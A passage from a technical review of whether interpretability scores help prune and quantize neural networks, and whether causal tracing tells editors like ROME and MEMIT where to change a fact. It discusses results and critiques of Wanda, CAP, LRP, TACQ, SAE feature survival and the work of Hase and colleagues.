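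This is consistent with the earlier finding that the L1 norm predicts which convolutional filters matter. A filter's norm adds up many real parameters, each of which training can adjust, but a virtual weight is a by-product of parameters that also serve thousands of other connections. It can therefore be large even if its size never helped reduce the training loss.

Readability predicts importance somewhat better than size does, but the result differs for units, features and connections. For whole units in image classifiers, having a clear class preference was almost unrelated to importance. For SAE features there is a real association, since the features that recur across runs tend to be both easier to describe and more important to the model's predictions. A connection can be meaningless even when both its endpoints are readable, as with the one between the tokens "IN" and "utions". Measuring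 importance first and then checking readability works better. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by measured effect, the top of the list consisted of sensible upper-case word endings.

However, the pruning result offers little guidance for making models smaller. Keeping 30% of 331 million virtual weights leaves about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other connections share, no edit to the original parameters can delete just one.

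## Choosing what to prune with interpretability scores

Engineers who want to make a model smaller by pruning have to choose which parameters to remove, and the standard methods for choosing don't use interpretability. Researchers have tried to improve on these methods with scores based on ablating attention heads, tracing outputs back through the network and extracting circuits. So far, these scores have worked about as well as the standard methods when the smaller model has to keep its general abilities. They help more when the model only has to keep one skill, although much of that gain comes from using data from the task, which the standard methods can use too.

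### Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT

A weight W_ij multiplies input j of a layer and adds the result to output i. Magnitude pruning scores the weight by its size, |W_ij|, and removes the lowest-scoring weights. Because it ignores the inputs, it can keep a large weight that has little effect because its input is always near zero, or remove a small weight that matters a lot because its input is large.

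*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which takes both into account:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖₂

Here ‖x_j‖₂ is the norm of input j (the square root of its summed squares) over a small set of text called the calibration data. Wanda compares each weight's score only with the scores of weights that feed the same output, and it removes the same share of weights from each output. It needs no gradients or retraining.

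SparseGPT also accounts for how the inputs vary together. It uses an approximate Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the layer's error) to choose which weights to remove, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. This takes more computation.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that the three methods minimise increasingly accurate versions of one quantity. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the average squared change in the layer's output is

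E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ = E[x xᵀ]

Magnitude pruning in effect replaces Σ with the identity matrix, as if all inputs were equally large and unrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, which holds the size of each input. SparseGPT uses the whole matrix, including the correlations. Suppose two inputs are always equal, and an output adds 0.5 times one and subtracts 0.5 times the other. The two terms cancel, so removing both weights leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Wanda gives both weights the same positive score, which doesn't account for this cancellation.

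All three methods measure damage to one layer's output, but not whether that damage affects the model's answer. Interpretability methods might be able to measure that effect.

### Tracing relevance back from the output

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, scored weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a score at the model's output and passes it backwards, dividing it at each unit among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i contributed z_ij = a_i·w_ij to unit j, whose total was z_j, then the connection receives

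R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

For example, a unit with relevance 0.8 and contributions of 3 and 1 passes 0.6 back along the first connection and 0.2 along the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A weight that strongly affects its own layer can still get a low score if that effect has little influence on later layers.

The experiment removed half the weights from each of three models, using 128 passages of web text as calibration data, and was repeated with three random samples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over a suite of tasks.

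| Model and measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama, perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| TinyLlama, accuracy | 48.74% | 41.38% | 45.46% | 44.71% |
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B, accuracy | 59.67% | 51.26% | 55.92% | 54.72% |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy | 63.91% | 38.77% | 57.07% | 55.18% |

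Wanda did slightly better than LRP in five of the six rows, and the gap in the sixth is within the margin of error. LRP traces each weight's effect through to the output, but with the usual amount of calibration text this brought no advantage over Wanda's score, which looks at one layer at a time. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report that LRP overtakes Wanda when it has more calibration text.

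LRP was more useful than Wanda for isolating the weights needed for a single task. Researchers pruned the weights in OPT-125M, a small language model, that seemed irrelevant to working out who received the drink in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When each method ranked weights in the way that worked best for it, LRP found smaller sets of weights that could still do the task than Wanda did.

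They also used LRP to remove unwanted behaviour. They computed each part's relevance on ordinary text, subtracted its relevance on prompts that led to toxic or repetitive output, and deleted the parts with the lowest scores. Deleting well under 1% of the neurons or weights in the targeted layers made the outputs less toxic or repetitive on average, with little or no change in perplexity. But the prompt-by-prompt results are for the same prompts used to choose the parts, so they don't show how well the deletions work on new prompts.

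### Causal Attribution Pruning

LRP estimates how much each part matters. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measured it by ablation, at least for attention heads. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), has six steps:

1. Collect 128 or 256 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).
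2. Set one head's output to zero and measure how much the loss on the correct answers rises: Δ(h) = E[L(model without h) − L(model)]. Do this for every head.
3. Repeat the measurement on three or five separate groups of problems and take the median, because removing a head sometimes raises the loss enormously on a few problems.
4. Convert each head's score to a factor between 1 and 10: I(h) = 1 + 9·(Δ(h) − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min).
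5. Multiply the size of each weight by the factor of its head: S_ij = |W_ij| · I(h). MLP weights belong to no head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer.
6. Set the weights with the lowest S to zero, across the whole model at once, until it reaches the chosen sparsity.

For example, two weights might feed the same output but belong to different heads. The first weight is 0.02, its head has a factor of 10, and its input has a norm of 5. The second weight is 0.15, its head has a factor of 1, and its input has a norm of 4.

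| Score | First weight | Second weight | Removed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 0.02 | 0.15 | First |
| Wanda | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | First |
| CAP | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 | Second |

CAP protects the small weight because its head is important, but a head can be important even if some of its weights are not, and CAP never measures the weights individually. The maximum factor of 10 is also a rule of thumb. With a maximum of 7, the first weight would score 0.14 and CAP would remove it first, as the other methods do.

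Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda on two models, giving both methods the same calibration data. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Sparsity and method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| 10%, Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.37 |
| 10%, CAP | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.44 |
| 20%, Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.70 |
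| 20%, CAP | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.57 |
| 50%, Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| 50%, CAP | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

CAP's best result is on ARC-Challenge at 20% sparsity, where it scored 70.8% to Wanda's 43.9%. On GSM8K at the same sparsity, it scored lower than Wanda, 65.4% to 72.1%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other at both 10% and 20% sparsity.

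There is reason to doubt that measuring heads caused the large gap. Wanda's GSM8K score is 12.6 points higher at 20% sparsity than at 10%, although removing more weights should not make a model better at maths. A swing of that size suggests that much of the variation between rows is noise. Similarly, both methods scored higher on ARC-Challenge at 50% sparsity than at 20% on Mistral.

Some of the scores probably reflect formatting more than reasoning. The evaluation counts an answer only if it appears on the last line in a fixed format. At 50% sparsity, Wanda scored 8.5% on four-way multiple-choice questions and CAP scored 6.9% on yes-or-no questions. Both scores are far worse than guessing, so the pruned models must often have failed to give a usable answer.

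The Wanda baseline also looks weak. Sheth and colleagues report a perplexity of 55.6 for Wanda at 50% sparsity, while Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report 9.86 with Llama-3-8B at the same sparsity. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues calibrated on web text instead of reasoning problems, which may explain some of the difference. Still, it is hard to know how CAP would compare with Wanda at its best.

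Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SparseGPT or plain magnitude pruning. The magnitude comparison matters more, because CAP leaves out the input norms that distinguish Wanda from magnitude pruning. They found that most heads in Llama-3's middle layers have scores near zero. Heads with similar scores get similar factors, so CAP ranks the weights in these heads much as magnitude pruning would. They attribute CAP's collapse at 50% sparsity to its crude treatment of MLP layers, which hold about 80% of the weights it can prune in this model. But magnitude pruning also ruins Llama-3-8B at 50%, so the missing input norms could be responsible. Researchers could test whether the ablations improve pruning by multiplying Wanda's score by the head factors and comparing the results with a control that randomly shuffles those factors among the heads.

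### Keeping a circuit

Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time on ordinary hardware, which still multiplies by the zeros. Removing whole heads and MLP layers makes a model smaller and usually faster. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2025) turns a circuit into a standalone model this way.

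One pruning method starts at GPT-2 small's last layer and replaces the output of one head or MLP layer at a time with zero or its average. If the model's predictions on a single task differ from the original model's by less than a threshold, the method permanently deletes that part before testing the next one. Replacing a part with zero removes it entirely, while replacing it with its average leaves a constant vector. Deleting a head removes 4·d·d_head parameters, or 196,608 in GPT-2 small, and deleting an MLP layer removes 2·d·d_mlp, or about 4.7 million.

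The method removed up to 82.77% of the parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, in tests on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: completing three-letter acronyms, naming the person who received something, and giving a plausible end year for a war. According to the paper, simply deleting everything outside a circuit found by the usual methods has disastrous results. In an ordinary circuit search, the rest of the network keeps running and supplies activations that the circuit may depend on.

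The result is a model for one kind of prompt, which is much easier to achieve than preserving a language model's general ability. A company that needs a model for one broad task, such as answering questions about a field, has to preserve more than this, but not all of the model's general ability.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, aimed for that middle ground with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision instead of removing them. Their method, TACQ, keeps a small fraction of the weights (typically 0.35%) at 16 bits and rounds the others to 2 or 3 bits. It selects that fraction with this score:

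S_ij = |W_ij| · |∂L/∂W_ij| · |Q(W_ij) − W_ij|

Q(W_ij) is the weight after rounding. The product of the last two terms estimates how much rounding the weight would change the loss. Researchers use the same calculation on activations to find circuits quickly. The first term protects important weights that lie close to a rounded value, for which the estimated change in loss would be near zero.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 66.5% at full precision. At 2 bits, it scored 49.2% with TACQ and 34.8% with the best competing method, SliM-LLM. At 3 bits, the scores were 63.3% and 62.0%.

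### How much of the gain comes from the data

A method that calibrates on exam questions may beat one that calibrates on encyclopedia text simply because its data is closer to the test. Xiao and colleagues separated the two effects by running both methods with three sets of calibration data and testing them on MMLU's humanities questions:

| Calibration data | SliM-LLM, 2 bits | TACQ, 2 bits | SliM-LLM, 3 bits | TACQ, 3 bits |
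| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text | 24.0% | 31.2% | 53.6% | 56.5% |
| Science and maths questions | 30.0% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| Humanities questions | 35.3% | 48.0% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method at both 3 and 2 bits, though TACQ beat SliM-LLM with every dataset. At 3 bits, switching from Wikipedia text to humanities questions added 4.9 points for SliM-LLM and 3.8 for TACQ, while switching from SliM-LLM to TACQ added 1.7 to 2.9. At 2 bits, changing the data added 11 to 17 points and changing the method added 7 to 13.

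Another experiment varied the score while keeping the data and the rest of the procedure fixed. At 2 bits, choosing weights by size alone gave 33.0% on MMLU, compared with 42.7% for the size of the gradient, 47.9% for the gradient multiplied by the weight, and 49.2% for the full score. Most of the improvement came from estimating how each weight affects the loss. Pruning researchers have used derivatives of the loss for this purpose since the late 1980s, long before mechanistic interpretability became a field.

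None of these scores, including CAP, LRP and TACQ, requires anyone to understand what the scored part of the model does. CAP, for example, uses only a head's effect on the loss. Compressing a model with these scores therefore tests whether interpretability's methods of measuring importance are useful for compression, but not whether the parts people can understand are the ones to keep.

Sheth and colleagues also tried calibrating CAP on Wikipedia text. Perplexity stayed about the same, but scores on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge tended to fall, especially at 20% sparsity. This suggests that task data matters, but they give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

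The best evidence that a circuit adds something beyond task data comes from image classification. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) studies DeiT-III, a transformer trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched the unpruned model for a circuit, a small set of nodes (such as neurons and attention heads' queries, keys and values) that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class. The search adjusted a mask over all the nodes, rewarding agreement with the full model and penalising every node kept. Nodes outside the circuit took their average values.

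Zhang then removed 70% of the weights and put some of them back, one class at a time. Restoring the weights between nodes in a class's own circuit, a few percent of the total, undid most of the fall in the log-probability of the correct class:

| Weights restored | Damage undone after Wanda | Damage undone after magnitude pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The class's own circuit | 93% | 81% |
| The same number from other classes' circuits or random nodes | at most 42% | at most 42% |
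| Weights with the best class-specific importance score | 65% | 66% |
| The class's own circuit, with the same number of weights as the row above | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% once Zhang restored the alligator circuit.

The third row is the important comparison. Zhang computed five importance scores from training images of the class, including a Wanda score and several gradient scores, so the scores also used task data. The circuit still beat the best of them by a wide margin. Part of its advantage may come from the search, which tests many combinations of nodes, whereas an importance score rates each weight separately. The experiment also repairs only one class at a time, by adding weights, so it doesn't show whether circuits for all 1,000 classes could produce a better pruned model at the same sparsity.

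### Parts that matter jointly

Scoring parts one at a time and removing the lowest-scoring ones assumes that the damage from removing a group roughly equals the sum of the damage from removing each member alone. Redundant parts break this assumption, as in the three-unit network, and so do parts that do little alone but a lot together.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured such effects in cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. These are transcoders whose features can each add to the residual stream at several later layers. Pruning here means choosing which features to keep and explain, so it does not shrink the language model. For two features b and c, they define

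synergy(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

where M is how much of the model's behaviour the listed features recover. Synergy is positive if the features achieve more together than separately, and negative if they overlap.

One feature in Llama responds to tokens beginning with "J". Its individual score was slightly too low to keep it. It has positive synergy (+0.156) with a later feature for given names, presumably because an initial J helps the model recognise a name such as Jacob. Its synergy with a feature specific to "Jacob" is −0.375, which suggests that the two features carry much of the same evidence.

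Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the top K features for each prompt. The first patches each feature separately. The second estimates the effect of each feature from gradients. The third starts with the gradient estimates but raises the scores of features near the cutoff if they have positive synergy with a sample of eight features that are safely above it. These are the results for Llama on sentences like the one about Mary and John, measured by how far the predictions are from the original model's (KL divergence, where lower is better):

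| Method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Gradient estimate | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient estimate with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Patching one feature at a time barely improved as the budget grew. Only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had a measurable effect on their own, because other features compensated when one was missing, so the method's choices beyond roughly the first 200 were random. Direct causal measurement did worse here than an estimate that takes less compute, and methods like CAP that rely on ablating one part at a time may have the same problem.

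Accounting for synergy helped modestly when choosing 50 features but made no difference with 200, probably because the larger set already included most of the useful partners. On Gemma, patching one feature at a time did about as well (0.81 against 0.82). Even 200 features recovered only 43% of Llama's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Still, it took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the gradient method's best 100.

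The synergy correction considers only pairs and ignores negative values, so it cannot find a group of backup heads like the eight in GPT-2 small. García-Carrasco and colleagues handle backups more directly by measuring again after every deletion. Once the main heads are gone, removing a backup does visible damage, so the procedure keeps it. Remeasuring after each deletion is practical for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, but not for billions of separate weights.

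A network can also depend on several inputs jointly, and pruning seems to remove some of these dependencies before others. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke down the outputs of two image classifiers into interactions, each the joint effect of a particular set of image patches. Light pruning mostly removed interactions among four or more patches, and accuracy hardly changed. About half of these complex interactions raised the score for the correct class and half lowered it, so losing them together had little net effect. Accuracy fell once pruning began to remove interactions among one to three patches, which generalised better to new images than the complex ones. This helps explain why networks tolerate light pruning, but it does not identify in advance which weights to remove.

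### Which features survive pruning

If pruning keeps what matters, the SAE features that survive it should be the important ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested this in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the models before and after pruning, and counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the second SAE were each other's best match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

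More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning. In Gemma 2 2B at 30% sparsity, the figures were 79% and 21%. Features that are rarely active also survived much more often than common ones:

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth of features | Most common fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
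| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are more vulnerable to pruning because they share many weights with other features. But the pattern may come from how they trained the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds shared only 1% to 4% of their features, far less than in the studies of recurring features in GPT-2 and Pythia. They trained each SAE on just 1.5 million tokens, and training on so little data tends to produce unstable features.

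The comparison before and after pruning used seed 0 as the reference, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, many features may match because training moved them little from those weights. Rare features would match most often, since training updates a feature mainly when it is active. Comparing SAEs with different seeds before and after pruning would test this explanation.

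They also tested whether surviving features affect the model's output more than the others do. They removed each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions. The two groups had almost identical effects, differing by no more than 1.2% in any model. In Gemma 3, for example, the average change was 0.695 for the survivors and 0.696 for the others.

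The measurement probably could not have detected a difference between the two groups, so this is weak evidence that survival and importance are unrelated. Removing one feature out of thousands should usually change very little, and 0.7 is a large change. Borobia and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compared the result with the original model. The reconstruction missed over a third of the variance in Gemma 3's activations, so most of the 0.7 is probably reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. Comparing against the full reconstruction would have isolated the effect of each feature.

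Gupte and colleagues avoided the problem of unstable features by keeping existing SAEs and applying them to pruned models. In Gemma-2-2B, they measured how well the SAE reconstructed activations and whether removing chosen features still had the intended effects:

| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude, 50% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
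| Success at removing a spurious correlation | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Success at affecting one concept and not others | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

After magnitude pruning, the SAE still explained most of the variance, but its features had lost 71% of their ability to affect one concept selectively. With Wanda, the loss was 27%. An engineer who prunes a model should therefore retest feature-based controls, even if the SAE still reconstructs activations well. The paper's theory correctly predicts that magnitude pruning does the most damage. It also predicts that SparseGPT does less damage than Wanda, which these results do not support.

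The study then used the SAE results to decide where to prune. Features in the middle layers were damaged most, apparently because damage from earlier layers accumulates there, so the study removed fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones. At the same average sparsity of 50%, this lowered Gemma-2-2B's perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This use of an interpretability measurement is promising, but the study did not compare it with existing methods that also vary sparsity by layer, so any schedule that prunes the early layers less might work as well.

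### Whether pruned models are easier to interpret

A network with fewer connections seems like it should be easier to understand. To test this, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% and 90% sparsity, then retrained it to recover accuracy. Retraining alone changes a model, so Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy as a control.

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Zhang's measure of modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits for individual classes did not use fewer nodes. At equal fidelity to their own models, circuits used 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the models pruned with Wanda. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

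The control, an unpruned copy that was also retrained, changed the interpretation of other results. A score for how well important neurons separate one class from the rest fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 after pruning to 70% and retraining. It fell further in the control, to 0.773, so the drop is not evidence that pruning made neurons less specific.

In an earlier study that Zhang cites, small language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero from the start did have simpler circuits, with about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss. Zhang's explanation is that training can organise a computation around the few connections available, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation.

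## Whether finding where a fact is stored shows where to edit it

Many methods for changing a fact in a language model first search for the part that holds the fact, then edit the weights there, an approach called locate-then-edit. The search has helped researchers find a kind of place that is good to edit on average, but it gives almost no help in choosing a layer for a particular fact. A successful edit is also poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights, because similar edits often succeed elsewhere in the model.

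### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known search method, causal tracing. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. To find the activations that carry this fact, the experimenter runs the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

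1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the experimenter records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

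The score for that token and layer is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

A large effect means that this activation carries enough information about the Space Needle to restore much of the probability of the correct answer. Restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output usually has little effect, so researchers who trace the two separately restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once.

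Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but the model computes its prediction directly from those.

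They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### ROME's rank-one edit

Causal tracing finds activations, but an edit has to change weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token form a key k, and the layer's output v = Wk holds what the model retrieves about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

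1. Find the key k\* by averaging the neuron activations for "Space Needle" over 50 short random openings.
2. Find a value v\* by gradient descent. This is an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's real output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the Space Needle doesn't turn into some other kind of thing.
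3. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the uncentred covariance of keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so the edit has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the edit moves the output in the same direction as it does for k\*, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). If C were the identity matrix and k\* had length 1, the output for a subject whose key had a dot product of 0.2 with k\* would change by a fifth as much.

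The second step searches for any output of this layer that leads the model to answer "Paris". This search doesn't require the layer to have stored "Seattle" before.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that they built for the purpose. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and the third gives how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects:

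| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method, uses gradients to find individual neurons that seem to hold a fact, then edits their output weights. Its edits barely worked here, even though it localizes facts more finely than ROME does.

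Several later methods build on ROME. MEMIT inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over a few neighbouring layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give its update for one layer as

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

Here K₁ holds the new keys, V₁ holds the values they should produce, and C again represents the keys to protect. With four layers, the first supplies a quarter of the required change, the second a third of what remains, and so on. AlphaEdit constrains the update further to protect existing knowledge. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) describe three more methods in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. R-ROME computes keys more consistently, which makes repeated edits more stable. EMMET inserts a batch of facts under exact constraints, and PMET optimises attention and MLP activations together. People using these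 methods typically choose the layers by causal tracing.

A single ROME edit sometimes wrecks the whole model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", and its perplexity on ordinary text rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had linked such collapses to prompts that start with a one-token subject, which can make the denominator in ROME's formula abnormal and the update enormous. An edit to Germany's capital, with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt, did not cause this damage. Failures like this come from how the update is calculated, so better localization would not prevent them.

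### Whether tracing predicts edit success

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, peaking at layer 18. Because this roughly matched the tracing results, they concluded that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

That comparison uses averages over many facts. Two averages can peak in the same region even if the layer that matters most for a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes the comparison one fact at a time.

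They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine different layers, including layer 6, ROME's default for this model. For each fact and layer, they calculated two scores:

tracing effect = (P_restored(true) − P_corrupted(true)) / (P_clean(true) − P_corrupted(true))

rewrite score = (P_after(false) − P_before(false)) / (1 − P_before(false))

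The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that restoring a layer recovers. In one trace with the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so a layer that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and used the largest effect at any token. The rewrite score is how much the edit raises the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

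If editing worked best where a fact resides, the two scores should rise together. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions across all the layers to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

| Factors in the regression | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
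| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so the exact choice of layer matters less than the 94.7% suggests. Most of the variation explained by the choice of layer is probably the difference between the last layer and all the others. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation within a layer for tracing to predict.

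The results for paraphrases are a better test of tracing because the choice of layer leaves much more of the variance unexplained. Layer choice explained 27.9% of the variance in how well an edit carried over to paraphrases, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%.

Hase and colleagues found similar results for GPT-2 XL, for a dataset of questions called ZSRE, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

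Causal tracing may locate individual facts badly, so these results don't show that storage is irrelevant to editing. Hase and colleagues found that the layer with the largest effect changes with the size of the restoration window. Benz and colleagues found that it also changes with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, they traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. They tried only a few examples, but a method that gives three different layers for one fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

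### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, which might explain why the scores don't match. Hase and colleagues tested this with four altered editing problems. Take the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain". The original problem, Error Injection, makes the model say "Sweden". The altered problems are:

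- Tracing Reversal: make the model give the answer it gave in tracing's corrupted run.
- Fact Erasure: make "Spain" less likely.
- Fact Amplification: make "Spain" more likely.
- Fact Forcing: add noise to the subject, as in tracing, and make the model say "Spain" anyway.

They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. This table gives the extra variance in rewrite scores, in percentage points, that the tracing effect explained once the regression included the choice of layer:

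| Problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Fact Forcing partly restores the link between tracing results and editing success, but only with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input. Fact Amplification trains the model toward the same answer without the noise, and the link is weaker. A plausible reason is that, with noisy input, the edited layer has to supply information that the noise removed, as the restored activation does in tracing. Fact Forcing has little practical use, however, because there is little need for a model to answer questions about scrambled subjects. Erasing a fact is a common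 goal, but for erasure, tracing results explained almost no additional variation in editing success.

### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. On this account, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. This is close to the original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If that conjecture is right, tracing an individual fact should not help much in choosing among those layers.

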